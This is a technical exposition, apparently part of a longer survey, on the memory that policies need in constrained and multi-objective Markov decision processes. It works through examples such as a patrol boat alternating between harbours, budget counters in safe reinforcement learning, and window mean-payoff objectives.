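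With two budgets, even finding a policy that stays within both is NP-hard. The proof uses the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. At each step, the agent counts the next number against one budget or the other, and each budget is half the total. A policy stays within both budgets only if the two groups have equal sums. So no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a roughly optimal policy within the budgets unless P = NP.

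These results do not show that the agent needs more memory. Nothing in either construction is random, so the policy is a fixed list such as "take the first item, leave the second", and the agent can follow it by counting steps, without tracking cost. In the reactor example, by contrast, the best policy is obvious, but the agent must track the total to follow it.

Planning takes longer when there are more possible totals. If the costs have many digits, every combination of earlier choices may produce a different total, so fifteen take-or-leave choices can produce 2¹⁵ = 32,768 totals. A counter with that many values takes only 15 bits, but the table of actions for each value is long. McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute on a problem with 15 steps. When the number of budgets is fixed and the costs have few digits, there are far fewer totals, and the exact method is efficient.

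### Rounding the counter

McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of a small amount ℓ before adding it, which reduces the number of possible totals. Rounding understates each cost by less than ℓ, so the agent overspends by at most Hℓ over H steps. Setting ℓ to ε/H limits the overspend to ε. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that respects the true budget, because rounding down never rules out a run within that budget.

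For example, suppose a task has 100 steps, costs that are never negative and a budget of 10. A designer who accepts an overspend of up to 1 can round the costs to multiples of 0.01. The counter then has 1,001 values, which fit in 10 bits. Reducing the permitted overspend to 0.1 gives 10,001 values, which take 14 bits. These figures are for the rounding method, and a cleverer policy might need less memory.

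A designer who cannot accept any overspend can run the same method with a budget of B − ε. The true total then never exceeds B, but the policy may earn much less. Suppose entering a single room uses exactly 1 unit of the budget and earns 10 points. With an anytime budget of 1, the robot enters and earns 10 points, but with a budget of 0.999 it earns nothing. Under an expectation constraint with the same 0.999 budget, it could still enter 99.9% of the time and earn 9.99 points on average.

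McMahan and Zhu tested both versions on knapsack problems with random values and weights between 0 and 1. They ran 10 trials for each length from 10 to 50 steps, with ε set to 10% of the budget. Even in the trials where the two versions differed most, the stricter one earned nearly as much as the other. On problems of up to 100 steps, the version that allows overspending took at most about two seconds. That test measured only speed, because 100 items weighing at most 1 each cannot exceed its budget of 100.

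### Counters in safe reinforcement learning

Neural network policies often face too many states for a designer to list every pair of state and remaining budget. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) instead gives the network the remaining budget as an extra input. This budget starts at B and falls by the cost of each step. If it drops below zero, the training program replaces the normal task score with a large penalty. Because the method changes only the environment, it works with many existing learning algorithms.

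With an infinite penalty, any optimal policy with a finite average penalty meets the anytime constraint, but in practice training uses a finite penalty and finds only an approximately optimal policy. Sootla and colleagues compared the method with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the average cost. One task used a simulated robot arm, and another used a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal near a hazard. The table gives costs recorded during training.

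| Task and budget | Method | Average cost | 90% of runs cost at most | 99% of runs cost at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 10 | Sauté | 4.51 | 8.78 | 9.12 |
| Arm, 10 | CPO | 9.95 | 11.69 | 13.18 |
| Wheeled robot, 20 | Sauté | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheeled robot, 20 | CPO | 17.92 | 52.00 | 58.04 |

CPO met the average budget on both tasks, but at least a tenth of its runs exceeded it. On the wheeled robot's task, those runs used more than twice the budget. Sauté mostly stayed within the budget but had slightly lower task scores than CPO, such as 2.77 against 2.93 on the wheeled robot's task. Sootla and colleagues report that a few Sauté runs exceeded the budget on that task, so it did not stay within the budget with probability one.

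They also removed the extra input while keeping the penalty, training each version five times and testing each trained policy on 100 runs. On a double-pendulum balancing task, the policy without the input left part of its budget unused and performed worse, much like the inspection robot that always turns back. On a simpler pendulum task, removing the input made little difference. Every run of that task started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at each step was also nearly the same across runs, and the input added little information.

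The same group extended the idea to average budgets in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), arguing that the remaining budget is often crucial there too. In their example, two safe paths cross inside a hazard zone. A robot that switches paths at the crossing spends too long in the zone, so it has to know which path it took. This shows that the robot needs memory if the limit applies to every run. Under an average budget, however, Altman's theorem guarantees an equally good policy that keeps no record of cost, as long as the policy can use the step number.

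The experiments do show that the extra input can make learning easier. On the simpler pendulum task with an average budget, a standard algorithm struggled to converge without the input, but with it and the same settings, the algorithm almost always kept the average cost within budget. Sootla and colleagues explain that costs are rare, so an algorithm without the input gets no signal of a violation until the run ends. They also tried starting with a strict budget and gradually relaxing it, for instance from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, which generally reduced violations during training but required more training data.

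A counter can even help an agent learn a policy that does not need one. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) studies endless tasks with a limit on the long-run average cost. It assumes that at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state, but the agent has to learn how the environment behaves. While learning, the agent keeps a running total of how far it has exceeded the limit. The higher the total, the larger the penalty for another violation, up to a maximum.

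After T steps, the reward lost during learning and the total violation both grow roughly in proportion to √T, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero. Earlier efficient methods for the same broad class of problems guaranteed only growth of roughly T^(2/3), which is faster. In 10 simulations of 32,000 steps each, the new method lost less reward and violated the constraint less than the group's earlier method. In a run of that length, its counter can take up to about 23 million values and so requires 25 bits to store, even though the best policy needs no counter.

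Under an expectation constraint, subtracting each cost from the budget can rule out every action, even when the agent's plan meets the constraint. Suppose the inspection robot has an average budget of half a unit. It can meet this by passing through the corridor and always turning back. But if it absorbs one unit in the corridor, its remaining budget becomes minus half a unit, which no action can satisfy. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) notes that tracking the exact remaining budget enforces the constraint in deterministic environments but not in random ones, where the paper's method tracks a different quantity. The method was designed for agents that learn from existing records, such as records of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, because learning by trial and error would be dangerous there.

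Yu and colleagues describe several other recent variants, including one by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2025) that limits the probability of reaching unsafe states. It blocks unsafe actions in an enlarged MDP without lowering the best achievable reward, if the designer knows how the safety-relevant part of the environment behaves. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses Sauté and its successor with changing budgets as its examples of state augmentation. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) criticises Sauté because a constraint that must hold with probability one can cause problems for dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation of values that many learning algorithms rely on.

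*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the same counter to text generation. Each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and a separate model assigns a safety cost to the response as it grows. The paper's system, InferenceGuard, samples several continuations at a time and keeps the most promising ones. A small network takes the remaining budget as an input and predicts whether each continuation will finish within it.

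Ji and colleagues tested the system on a dataset with 3,400 test examples, using a budget of 10. Every response stayed within the budget with Beaver-7B-v3, a model already trained for safety, compared with 91.04% with Alpaca-7B, which had no such training. Their theorem guarantees safety with probability one for an optimal policy, if one with finite cost exists, but a search over a limited number of samples may not find a safe response.

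They also tried adding the counter to two methods that choose one token at a time, but it did not help. The remaining budget had no effect on those methods until it ran out, and by then they could not recover. InferenceGuard looks ahead, so it can use the counter. Anyone with the prompt, the response so far and the cost model can recompute the counter, so it adds no information that is missing from the text.

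## Meeting a target exactly or almost exactly

A designer who accepts a small overspend can shrink a cost counter by rounding it. In tasks that never end, an agent may need an ever-growing record to meet a target exactly, but no memory at all to come within a small shortfall of it.

*Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-Run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) studies agents that must keep several long-run averages above their targets at once, such as a computer system balancing performance against power consumption. A long-run average is the value that the average reward per step settles towards or, if it never settles, the lowest level it keeps returning to.

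Suppose some policy meets all the targets with a given probability. Brázdil and colleagues prove that, for any error above zero, a memoryless policy with random choices can come within that error of every target with at least the same probability. Meeting the targets exactly may take infinitely many memory states. With a single average in a finite MDP, a deterministic memoryless policy is exactly optimal, so the need for memory comes from combining averages.

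### Two harbours and one boat

Their example has only two states. Suppose a patrol boat guards an east harbour and a west harbour. Each hour it either stays or crosses to the other harbour, which takes the whole hour. An hour in the east gives a reward of (1, 0), an hour in the west gives (0, 1), and a crossing gives (0, 0). The target is (1/2, 1/2), so in the long run the boat must guard each harbour for half of all hours.

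This target leaves no time for crossings, but the boat can't stop crossing, because one harbour's average would then fall to zero. It has to cross infinitely often while the share of time it spends crossing shrinks to zero.

A boat that stays n hours on every visit repeats a cycle of 2n + 2 hours and guards each harbour for n of them. Each harbour's share of the boat's time is therefore n/(2n + 2). The boat needs n + 1 memory states to count the hours since it arrived.

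| Hours per stay | Share of time at each harbour | Memory states | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.45 | 10 | 4 |
| 99 | 0.495 | 100 | 7 |
| 999 | 0.4995 | 1,000 | 10 |

With m memory states and two harbours, no deterministic policy can guarantee each harbour more than a 1/2 − 1/(2m) share of the boat's time in the long run. There are 2m pairs of position and memory state, and the current pair determines everything that follows, so the boat eventually repeats a cycle of some length L, which is at most 2m hours. If the cycle contains no crossing, one harbour gets nothing. Otherwise it contains at least two crossings, there and back, which leaves at most L − 2 hours for guarding. One of the harbours gets at most half of those hours, a share of 1/2 − 1/L, which is at most 1/2 − 1/(2m). A boat that counts its hours achieves exactly that share, so halving the shortfall from 1/2 requires twice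 as many memory states, or one more bit.

Even with random choices, every finite-memory policy has probability zero of meeting the exact target of one half for each harbour. The boat moves at random among the same finite set of pairs, and with probability one it eventually enters a group of pairs that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. If the group includes both harbours, crossings take up a fixed, positive share of the time, so the two guarding shares add up to less than 1. If it includes only one harbour, the other harbour's share is zero.

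### Ever longer stays

The boat can reach one half by staying one hour on its first visit, two on its second, three on its third, and so on. After 2j visits it has spent j² hours at one harbour, j² + j at the other and 2j on crossings. Both shares tend to 1/2 as j grows, from 0.485 and 0.495 after 100 visits to 0.4985 and 0.4995 after 1,000. The shares drift a little during each visit, but the fraction of the total time taken up by a single stay shrinks to zero, so the drift does too.

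The stays must not grow too fast. If they doubled each time, the latest stay would make up about half of all the hours so far. At the end of each stay, the boat would have spent about two thirds of its time at one harbour and one third at the other, so each average would keep falling back to about 1/3.

The boat can follow a timetable fixed in advance, so the only memory it needs is a step counter. The general construction by Brázdil and colleagues also switches at fixed step numbers, moving through a series of memoryless policies, each closer to the target than the last. Each policy runs long enough to outweigh all earlier steps in the average, and long enough that the next policy's unsettled start barely affects that average. The chance that the i-th policy misses its mark is at most 1/2ⁱ. These chances have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many policies miss.

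The memory is unbounded, but it grows slowly. A count of hours fits in 20 bits for more than a century. Anyone with a clock and the timetable can also work out where the boat should be. But by the end of that century, each stay leaves the other harbour unguarded for about 55 days. A designer who cares about gaps in protection would probably prefer a boat that falls slightly short of the target.

### Crossing at random

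A memoryless boat can cross with the same probability p every hour. In the long run it begins half of its hours at each harbour and spends a share p of all its hours crossing, so it spends a share (1 − p)/2 at each harbour. That share is 0.45 when p = 0.1 and 0.495 when p = 0.01. These match the averages in the first two rows of the table, and the boat achieves them with probability one and no memory. It can't reach 1/2, because that would require p = 0, and then it would never leave its first harbour.

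The memoryless boat needs the random choices because a deterministic memoryless policy either stays at one harbour forever or crosses every hour, and in both cases at least one harbour gets nothing. The random boat's visits are irregular, like those of the coin-tossing patrol robot. With p = 0.01, about one visit in 150 lasts 500 hours or more, while the boat that counts always leaves after 99 hours.

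How much memory the boat needs depends on where the designer allows slack. If the target stays at exactly one half but the boat only has to meet it with a probability of 1%, finite memory is still not enough, because every finite-memory policy succeeds with probability zero. If the designer instead lowers the target to 0.499, the boat needs no memory, because it can meet the target with probability one by crossing with probability 0.002 each hour.

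### The same target as an average over runs

Meeting the target exactly also takes much less memory if the target only has to hold on average over all runs. The boat can toss a fair coin at the start to choose a harbour, then stay there forever. It then guards each harbour half the time on average, although in every run it leaves one of them almost or entirely unguarded. This policy needs two memory states, to record whether the boat has already tossed the coin. Brázdil and colleagues show that two memory states are always enough for targets of this kind, however many averages the target involves, provided the policy may also update its memory at random.

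Allowing a near miss doesn't always remove the need for that bit. Suppose the boat starts in the east and can cross to the west but never return. If a memoryless boat has any chance of crossing each hour, it eventually crosses and stays in the west, so its averages are (0, 1). If it never crosses, they are (1, 0). A boat that remembers its coin toss averages (1/2, 1/2), and even a target of (0.4, 0.4) requires the bit. Brázdil and colleagues use an example of this form to correct an earlier paper, which claimed that memoryless policies always come arbitrarily close to such targets.

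### A machine that must keep returning for inspection

A single average can cause the same difficulty when the agent also has a temporal goal, which is a requirement on the order or recurrence of events. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) gives a two-state example, which we can think of as a machine that earns 1 point for each hour it runs and nothing for each hour of inspection. The machine must return for inspection infinitely often, and its policy cannot make random choices.

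Without memory, the machine can average at most 1/2, by alternating between running and inspection. With two memory states, it can average 2/3 by running for two hours between inspections. To average 1 − 1/b, it needs at least b/2 memory states, and b are enough. An average of 0.99 therefore requires between 50 and 100 memory states, which is six or seven bits.

No machine with a finite number of memory states can achieve an average of exactly 1, but a machine with unbounded memory can. It runs for 2 hours after the first inspection, 4 after the second, 8 after the third, and so on. After ten of these cycles its average is 0.995, and its next run lasts 2,048 hours. Doubling works here, unlike in the harbour example, because only one average has to stay high and each inspection lowers it by less than the one before.

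Najib proves that this pattern holds in general for one average combined with a temporal goal, even when other agents work against the controlled agents. Let v be the highest threshold that policies with unlimited memory can guarantee or approach. Finite memory is enough for every threshold below v, so only v itself can require infinite memory. For a fixed environment and goal, the worst-case number of memory states grows in proportion to the denominator of the threshold written as a fraction. It is still unknown whether the same holds for several averages combined with a temporal goal.

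If the machine can choose at random, it can get close to 1 without memory. A machine that has a 1% chance of going for inspection after each hour of running averages just over 0.99. As with the patrol robot's coin, the inspections continue with probability one, but in some possible runs they stop.

### Models with infinitely many states

A model of a queue with no maximum length has infinitely many states, and some guarantees that need no memory in a finite MDP need a counter there. Mayr and Munday studied three goals for such models. The agent tries to maximise the probability that, in the long run, one of these quantities does not stay below zero or keep falling below it by more than some fixed amount:

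- the individual rewards (point payoff);
- the average reward so far (mean payoff);
- the total reward so far (total payoff).

The memory needed depends on the goal and on whether any state has infinitely many possible next states.

| Goal | Finitely many next states | Infinitely many next states |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rewards | None | Step counter |
| Average so far | Step counter and reward counter | Step counter and reward counter |
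| Total so far | Reward counter | Step counter and reward counter |

Each entry lists the memory needed in the worst case. That memory is always enough, but in some MDPs finite memory alone is not, and where an entry lists two counters, finite memory with only one of them is not enough either. Random choices don't reduce the requirement. In finite MDPs, by contrast, the first two goals need no memory.

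Every entry applies both to exactly optimal policies, where they exist, and to near-optimal ones. This is consistent with the result of Brázdil and colleagues because the two results allow different kinds of slack. A near-optimal policy in Mayr and Munday's sense may have a slightly lower probability of success, but the threshold stays at exactly zero. In the harbour example, too, accepting a lower probability of success didn't remove the need for memory.

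Mayr and Munday use state augmentation to show that the counters are enough. If every state records the number of steps and the total reward, it also determines the average so far. Treating that average as an individual reward turns the second goal into the first. The enlarged model already contains a step counter, so the policy needs no further memory.

### An accident risk that has to keep falling

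One of Mayr and Munday's examples, adapted from earlier work, shows why a step counter can be necessary. In every round, an agent chooses a level of care i = 1, 2, 3, …, and level i carries an accident risk of 1/2ⁱ. An accident costs 1 point, which the agent gets back on the next step. The agent succeeds if it has only finitely many accidents.

An agent with finite memory has a fixed accident risk in each memory state, even if it chooses its level of care at random. There are finitely many of these risks and each is above zero, so the smallest is also above zero. The risk in every round is at least that large, so with probability one the accidents never stop.

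An agent with a step counter can become more careful at every step, so that its risks add up to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Because the sum is finite, the accidents stop with probability one. A reward counter wouldn't help, because the total reward is always zero when the agent chooses.

A designer who accepts a 99% or even a 1% chance of success still has to provide the step counter, since finite memory succeeds with probability zero. If the designer instead accepts accidents in fewer than 1% of rounds, the agent needs no memory, because it can choose level 7 every round, which has a risk of 1/128.

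### Spending exactly what came in

A harder example shows why the average so far can require a reward counter. In round n, the agent receives a random grant of between 0 and k(n) units, where the limit k(n) slowly rises without bound. The agent then decides how many units to spend on safety. The less it spends, the higher the risk of a permanent disaster. The state doesn't show the size of the grant.

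The agent has to spend exactly what it received. A unit in each round is worth far more than all the money from earlier rounds, so overspending by even one unit pulls the average below −1. The harm from underspending is less obvious and depends on whether the sum of the risks over all rounds is finite.

In round n, a grant of 0 has probability 1/log n, and spending 0 carries a disaster risk of 1/(n log n). Spending 0 when the grant is 0 therefore adds a risk of 1/(n (log n)²) in that round, and these risks have a finite sum. In later rounds, a grant of one unit has probability 1/log log n. Spending 0 after such a grant adds a risk of 1/(n log n log log n), and these risks have an infinite sum. An agent that keeps making this mistake eventually meets disaster with probability one.

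An agent with a reward counter can read the size of the grant from its balance. It can also skip enough early rounds to make the remaining risk arbitrarily small, so its chance of success can be as close to one as it likes. An agent with finite memory eventually faces more grant sizes than it has memory states. Two sizes then lead to the same memory state, and whatever the agent spends is wrong for at least one of them. Mayr and Munday prove that the resulting risks always add up to infinity, so the agent succeeds with probability zero.

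A step counter doesn't help, because the state already reveals the step number. Mayr and Munday built a second version in which chance varies the length of the round instead of the grant. In that version, the state reveals the total reward, and the agent needs a step counter to match the random choice. The agent needs both counters if a coin toss at the start decides which version it faces.

The finite-memory agent's failure can take a very long time to appear. By Mayr and Munday's definitions, the fourth grant size first appears in a round whose number has more than 1.6 million digits. Until then, two bits are enough to record the grant. The example also relies on rewards that grow without limit. For the total reward so far, the same result holds with rewards of only −1, 0 and 1. For the average reward so far, Mayr and Munday leave open whether it holds with bounded rewards if the state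 reveals the step number.

### When the exact optimum needs less memory

For some goals, exactly optimal policies need less memory than near-optimal ones. *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) studies parity objectives, in which every state has a number from a finite list and a run succeeds if the highest number that appears infinitely often is even. Many temporal goals take this form. Finite MDPs with parity objectives always have an exactly optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless.

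The table gives the memory needed in models with infinitely many states, where a state may also have infinitely many possible next states.

| Goal | Near-optimal policy | Exactly optimal policy, if one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Visit bad states only finitely often | Step counter | Step counter |
| Visit good states infinitely often | Step counter and one bit | At most a step counter |
| Any parity objective | Step counter and one bit | Step counter and one bit |

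If every state has finitely many possible next states, the policies that use only a step counter no longer need it, but those that need a step counter and one bit still need both. Avoiding bad states altogether takes no memory in a finite MDP, but near-optimal success can require a step counter if some states have infinitely many possible next states.

In the second row, near-optimal policies need the extra bit only in MDPs that have no exactly optimal policy. As with the window objectives, the stricter goal seems to need less memory because its worst case excludes those MDPs, which are the hardest.

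One bit and a step counter are enough, however long the list of numbers is. With probability one, every successful run eventually succeeds through one particular even number. An agent could use extra bits to remember which one it is aiming for, which would take three more bits with eight even numbers. Kiefer and colleagues instead construct policies that rarely switch from one even number to another, so the agent doesn't have to store its choice.

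### Deadlines

If an agent has to reach a goal within T steps, the best action may depend on how many steps remain. Counting them takes up to log₂ T bits, which grows without limit as the deadline moves further away. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen (2012), in *Strategy complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision processes and simple stochastic games*, show that an agent which may fall short of the best success probability by ε never needs more than the following number of bits, where n is the number of states:

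log₂ log₂ (1/ε) + n + 1

The deadline T doesn't appear in the formula. If T is at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ log₂(1/ε), the agent can ignore the deadline and follow the best policy without one, which is memoryless and loses at most ε. If T is smaller, the agent can count to T using no more bits than the formula allows.

With ten states and a permitted loss of one in a million, the formula gives about 15.3, so 16 bits are enough. Reducing the permitted loss to one in a trillion adds one bit. The bound also holds when the agent faces an opponent. Some MDPs need at least a fixed fraction of the bound.

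Suppose, for example, that an agent has 20 moves and starts in a waiting room, which it leaves with probability one half on each move. It must then choose between a slow route, which takes three moves and always works, and a fast one, which takes two moves and works half the time. The fast route is better only if exactly two moves remain. The agent has to count 18 moves to recognise that moment, which takes about five bits. If it always takes the slow route, it needs no memory and succeeds only about two fewer times per million runs, because it rarely stays in the waiting room that long.

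An exactly optimal policy can need a clock even when the deadline is very distant. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen describe a family of MDPs in which every optimal policy repeats a timetable whose length grows at least as fast as 2^(c√(n log n)) for some constant c > 0. A near-optimal policy can ignore such a distant deadline and needs no memory.

### When the last bit of exactness costs memory

In a finite MDP, an exact long-run target can require unbounded memory when policies approach it by making a necessary event ever rarer. The boat must keep crossing and the machine must keep returning for inspection, but each crossing or inspection takes time that the target doesn't allow for. A policy that repeats a fixed pattern spends a fixed share of its time on these events, so it falls short of the target.

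This can happen only if the target is exactly at the limit of what is achievable. If the boat's target is even slightly below one half, a memoryless policy can meet it in full by aiming a little higher. Lowering the requirement from "at least 50%" to "at least 49.9%" can therefore take the policy from needing a record that grows forever to needing no record at all.

Some targets at the limit of what is achievable can be met with little memory. Najib describes two warehouse robots that have to serve a left and a right loading bay. Each delivery earns 4 points for the production line that the bay supplies. If other traffic blocks the aisle, the robots spend a step recovering, and each line loses 1 point. When traffic blocks them as often as it can, alternating between the bays gives each line 2 points every six steps, an average of 1/3 per step. No policy can guarantee both lines a higher average.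 The robots reach this limit exactly with only one bit of memory, which records the bay they served last. They return to the same staging area after every delivery, so switching bays takes no extra time.

In a finite MDP, an optimal policy needs no memory for a single long-run average or a single parity objective, though adding a requirement that must hold on every run can change this. With a deadline, an optimal policy needs at most enough bits to count the steps. In models with infinitely many states, even a near-optimal policy may need an unbounded counter. In those cases, accepting a slightly lower probability of success doesn't remove the need for the counter, so the designer has to relax the goal itself, for instance by accepting a low accident rate instead of requiring that accidents eventually stop.

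## Combining promises about every run with promises about likely runs

In a finite MDP, a policy can achieve either the best long-run average or the best worst-case average without memory. A policy that has to do well by both measures may need a counter, because it has to detect when a run is going badly and make up the loss.

Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, call this problem beyond worst-case synthesis. The designer sets a threshold that every run must beat, whatever the environment does, and a higher target for the average result when the environment follows a known probability model. The commuter who wants the shortest average trip but must always arrive within 60 minutes is an example. If the probability model itself needs no memory, the commuter only has to track the minutes spent so far, so one memory state for each total up to the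 deadline is enough. The two promises are harder to combine in a task that never ends, where no deadline caps the total.

### A floor under a long-run average

Suppose a robot does one job after another. A safe job always earns 2 points. A risky job earns 15 points or loses 10, with equal probability, so it averages 2.5. The designer wants the robot to average more than 2 points per job, and also requires the long-run average to stay above zero on every run, even one where all the risky jobs fail.

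The robot needs no memory to keep either promise alone. Always taking the safe job guarantees the floor, and always taking the risky job gives the higher average. Choosing between the jobs at random doesn't keep both promises, because on some possible runs the robot picks the risky job every time and fails every time.

The robot can keep both promises by doing six safe jobs after each failure. These earn 12 points, which more than covers the loss of 10. On the worst run it gains 2 points every seven jobs, and on average it earns 2.125 points per job. This takes seven memory states, one for the risky job and six for the recovery. A robot that keeps the floor with fewer than seven states must eventually stop taking risky jobs, so its long-run average is only 2 points per job.

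The example belongs to a family that Bruyère and colleagues use to prove a lower bound on memory. If the risky job can lose X points and earn X + 5, the robot has to count about X/2 safe jobs after a failure. The number of memory states therefore grows in proportion to the size of the rewards, and the number of bits needed to store them grows with the number of digits in the rewards.

To get closer to 2.5, the robot has to take more risky jobs before it checks its total. The general method repeats three steps:

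1. Follow the policy with the best average for K steps and add up the rewards.
2. If the total is above zero, return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, follow the policy with the best worst case for L steps, then return to step 1. L is large enough to bring the total above zero even if everything in step 1 went wrong.

The table applies this method to the robot, counting jobs instead of steps. The memory column gives figures for a robot that counts its jobs and successes separately, and a more efficient encoding might need less memory.

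| Risky jobs before each check | Safe jobs in a recovery | Chance of needing a recovery | Average points per job | Memory states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 50% | 2.125 | 7 |
| 10 | 51 | 38% | 2.17 | 106 |
| 100 | 501 | 2.8% | 2.44 | 5,551 |
| 400 | 2,001 | 0.004% | 2.4999 | 82,201 |

As K grows, the length of a recovery grows in proportion, but the chance of needing one falls exponentially, so the average time lost to recoveries shrinks towards zero and the robot's average approaches 2.5. Even the policy in the last row needs only 17 bits. Bruyère and colleagues prove that the number of memory states never has to grow faster than a polynomial in the size of the model, the rewards and the targets.

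No finite-memory policy can average exactly 2.5 while maintaining the floor, because it must use a fixed share of its time for recoveries. A policy with unbounded memory can do both by increasing K after each recovery, much as the patrol boat reached its exact target by making longer and longer stays.

The robot needs all of this memory only because the floor must hold on every run. If the floor only has to hold with probability one, the robot can always take the risky job, because its long-run average is then 2.5 with probability one. In a review of related work, Gaba credits this relaxation to Clemente and Raskin, who also found that it makes the synthesis problem easier. For long-run averages, the relaxed problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but none is known for a floor that must hold on every run. Other researchers have studied a floor that must hold with a stated probability, such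 as 95%, while the policy maximises its average.

### Making up every loss within a window

A guaranteed minimum long-run average still permits very long bad spells. The robot in the last row of the table could fail 400 jobs in a row before it started to recover. The window objectives described earlier, known as window mean payoff, rule out such spells.

A window opens at every step and closes once the average reward since it opened reaches the target. From some point on, every window must close within ℓ steps in the fixed version, or within a bound that can differ between runs in the bounded version.

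Gaba studies policies that must meet a low target on every run and a higher target with probability one, or with probability as close to one as desired. One example has two promises that need no memory separately but at least three memory states together. We can think of it as a robot that moves between a hub, three rooms and a gate:

| Move | Points |
|---|---|
| Room 3 to the hub | −3 |
| Room 2 to the hub | −2 |
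| Room 1 to the hub | −1 |
| Hub to room 2 | +3 |
| Hub to room 1 | +2 |
| Hub to the gate | +1 |

At the gate, the robot randomly either moves on to a place where it earns 5 points per step forever or returns to room 3. It neither gains nor loses points at the gate. The robot's only choice is where to go from the hub.

On every run, windows of length 2 must reach an average of zero, so from some time on the robot has to make up every loss on its next move. With probability one, it must also reach an average of 5, which requires getting through the gate.

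To keep only the sure promise, the robot can go from the hub to room 2 every time, losing 2 points and gaining 3. To keep only the promise about the gate, it can go straight to the gate every time, and with probability one it eventually gets through. But on a run where it never gets through, it loses 3 points after each attempt and regains only 1 on its next move.

To keep both promises, the robot has to take a longer route back to the gate:

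1. After leaving room 3, it has lost 3 points, and only the move to room 2 earns them back.
2. After leaving room 2, it has lost 2 points. It could return to room 2, but it has to go to room 1 at some point to make progress.
3. After leaving room 1, it has lost 1 point, which the move to the gate earns back.

The robot must take three different actions from the same hub, so it needs three memory states. On a run where the gate never opens, it repeats this tour forever and still makes up every loss immediately. Choosing randomly doesn't reduce the memory needed, because a wrong turn leaves a loss uncovered and the robot could keep making wrong turns. The memory isn't hard to reconstruct, since it records only which room the robot has just left.

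With n rooms arranged in the same way, the robot needs n memory states, even though the windows still have length 2. Two states would be enough for either promise alone.

In the bounded version, the robot can also need memory to accumulate points before an attempt. In another of Gaba's examples, the agent loses 10 points on each of three moves in a failed attempt and can gain 1 point per step by waiting. To keep its windows closing on every run, it has to wait 30 steps between attempts, which takes 31 memory states. Again, neither promise alone needs any memory.

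### Trying N times and then stopping

Sometimes no amount of memory lets a policy keep both a sure promise and an almost-sure one. Suppose a robot has a steady job that earns 1 point per step. It can leave to try a locked door, which takes two steps and earns nothing. The door opens with probability one half, and the robot then earns 5 points per step from then on. Otherwise, it returns to its job. The designer requires windows of length 2 to reach an average of 1 on every run, and also wants the robot to get through the door.

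To get through with probability one, the robot has to keep trying while the door stays shut. But then, in one possible run, it tries infinitely often and always fails. Each failed attempt leaves a window with an average of zero after two steps, and the sure promise allows only finitely many such windows. If the robot gives up after N failures, the chance that it never gets through is 1/2ᴺ, which is above zero. So no policy can keep both promises.

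Trying less and less often doesn't help, because the window objective counts every violation, however rare. It would help if the objective only required a long-run average of at least 1. The robot could then keep doubling the time between attempts, so that the share of time spent on them shrank toward zero. It would average at least 1 on every run and still get through with probability one.

The robot can keep the weaker, limit-sure promise by counting its retries. It can try N times and then must stay at its steady job, much as the commuter gave up on the train after n failed chances.

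| Attempts allowed | Chance of getting through | Memory states | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 99.90% | 11 | 4 |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 21 | 5 |
| 40 | more than 99.9999999999% | 41 | 6 |

The sure promise holds in every row, since the robot fails at most N times before it settles down. A smaller risk requires a larger counter, but reducing the chance of failure from one in a million to one in a trillion takes only one extra bit of memory.

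Without the sure promise, the robot would need no counter, because it could keep trying the door forever and get through with probability one. Gaba notes that for window objectives alone, almost-sure and limit-sure success are possible in exactly the same MDPs. They can be possible in different MDPs only when the policy must also keep a promise on every run.

The counter grows much faster when success takes several lucky moves in a row. Suppose the robot must pass m doors, each opening with probability p, and any failure sends it back to the first. The probability that a successful streak starts at any given attempt is pᵐ, so the chance that the robot has passed all the doors after N attempts is at most N × pᵐ. To succeed with probability 1 − ε, it needs at least (1 − ε)/pᵐ attempts.

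By this bound, a 99% chance of success with ten doors and fair coins takes at least 1,014 attempts. The actual number is about 9,400, and a counter that large needs 14 bits. Each extra door roughly doubles the number of attempts, which adds about one bit to the counter.

### Why the weaker promise can have the larger bound

The next table lists the worst-case number of memory states from Gaba's results. In it, n is the number of states in the MDP, w is the largest reward or loss in one step, p is the smallest probability of any chance move, and ε is the permitted risk of missing the higher target. The entries for combined promises omit constant factors.

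| Promise | Fixed window of length ℓ | Bounded window |
|---|---|---|
| Sure only | ℓ − 1 to ℓ | 1 |
| Almost-sure only | ℓ − 1 to ℓ | 1 |
| Sure and almost-sure | max(n, ℓ) to nℓ | nw to n³w |
| Sure and limit-sure | (1 − ε)/pᵐ + ℓ to n log(1/ε)/pⁿ + ℓ | (1 − ε)/pᵐ to n log(1/ε)/pⁿ |

In the last row, m is (n − 1)/2. Gaba's summary has n as the exponent in the lower bound too, but the example in the proof, a row of m doors, has 2m + 1 states, so the proof supports only the smaller exponent.

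The last row, for limit-sure promises, has the largest bounds even though a limit-sure promise is weaker than an almost-sure one. This is possible because the two rows cover different MDPs, as in the earlier worst-case comparisons. The row-of-doors MDP counts towards only the limit-sure bound, because no policy can keep the almost-sure promise there.

When one policy can keep both the sure and almost-sure promises, the ordering result implies that about nℓ memory states are enough for either combination. In that case, relaxing "with probability one" to "with probability 99.9%" never requires an exponential counter.

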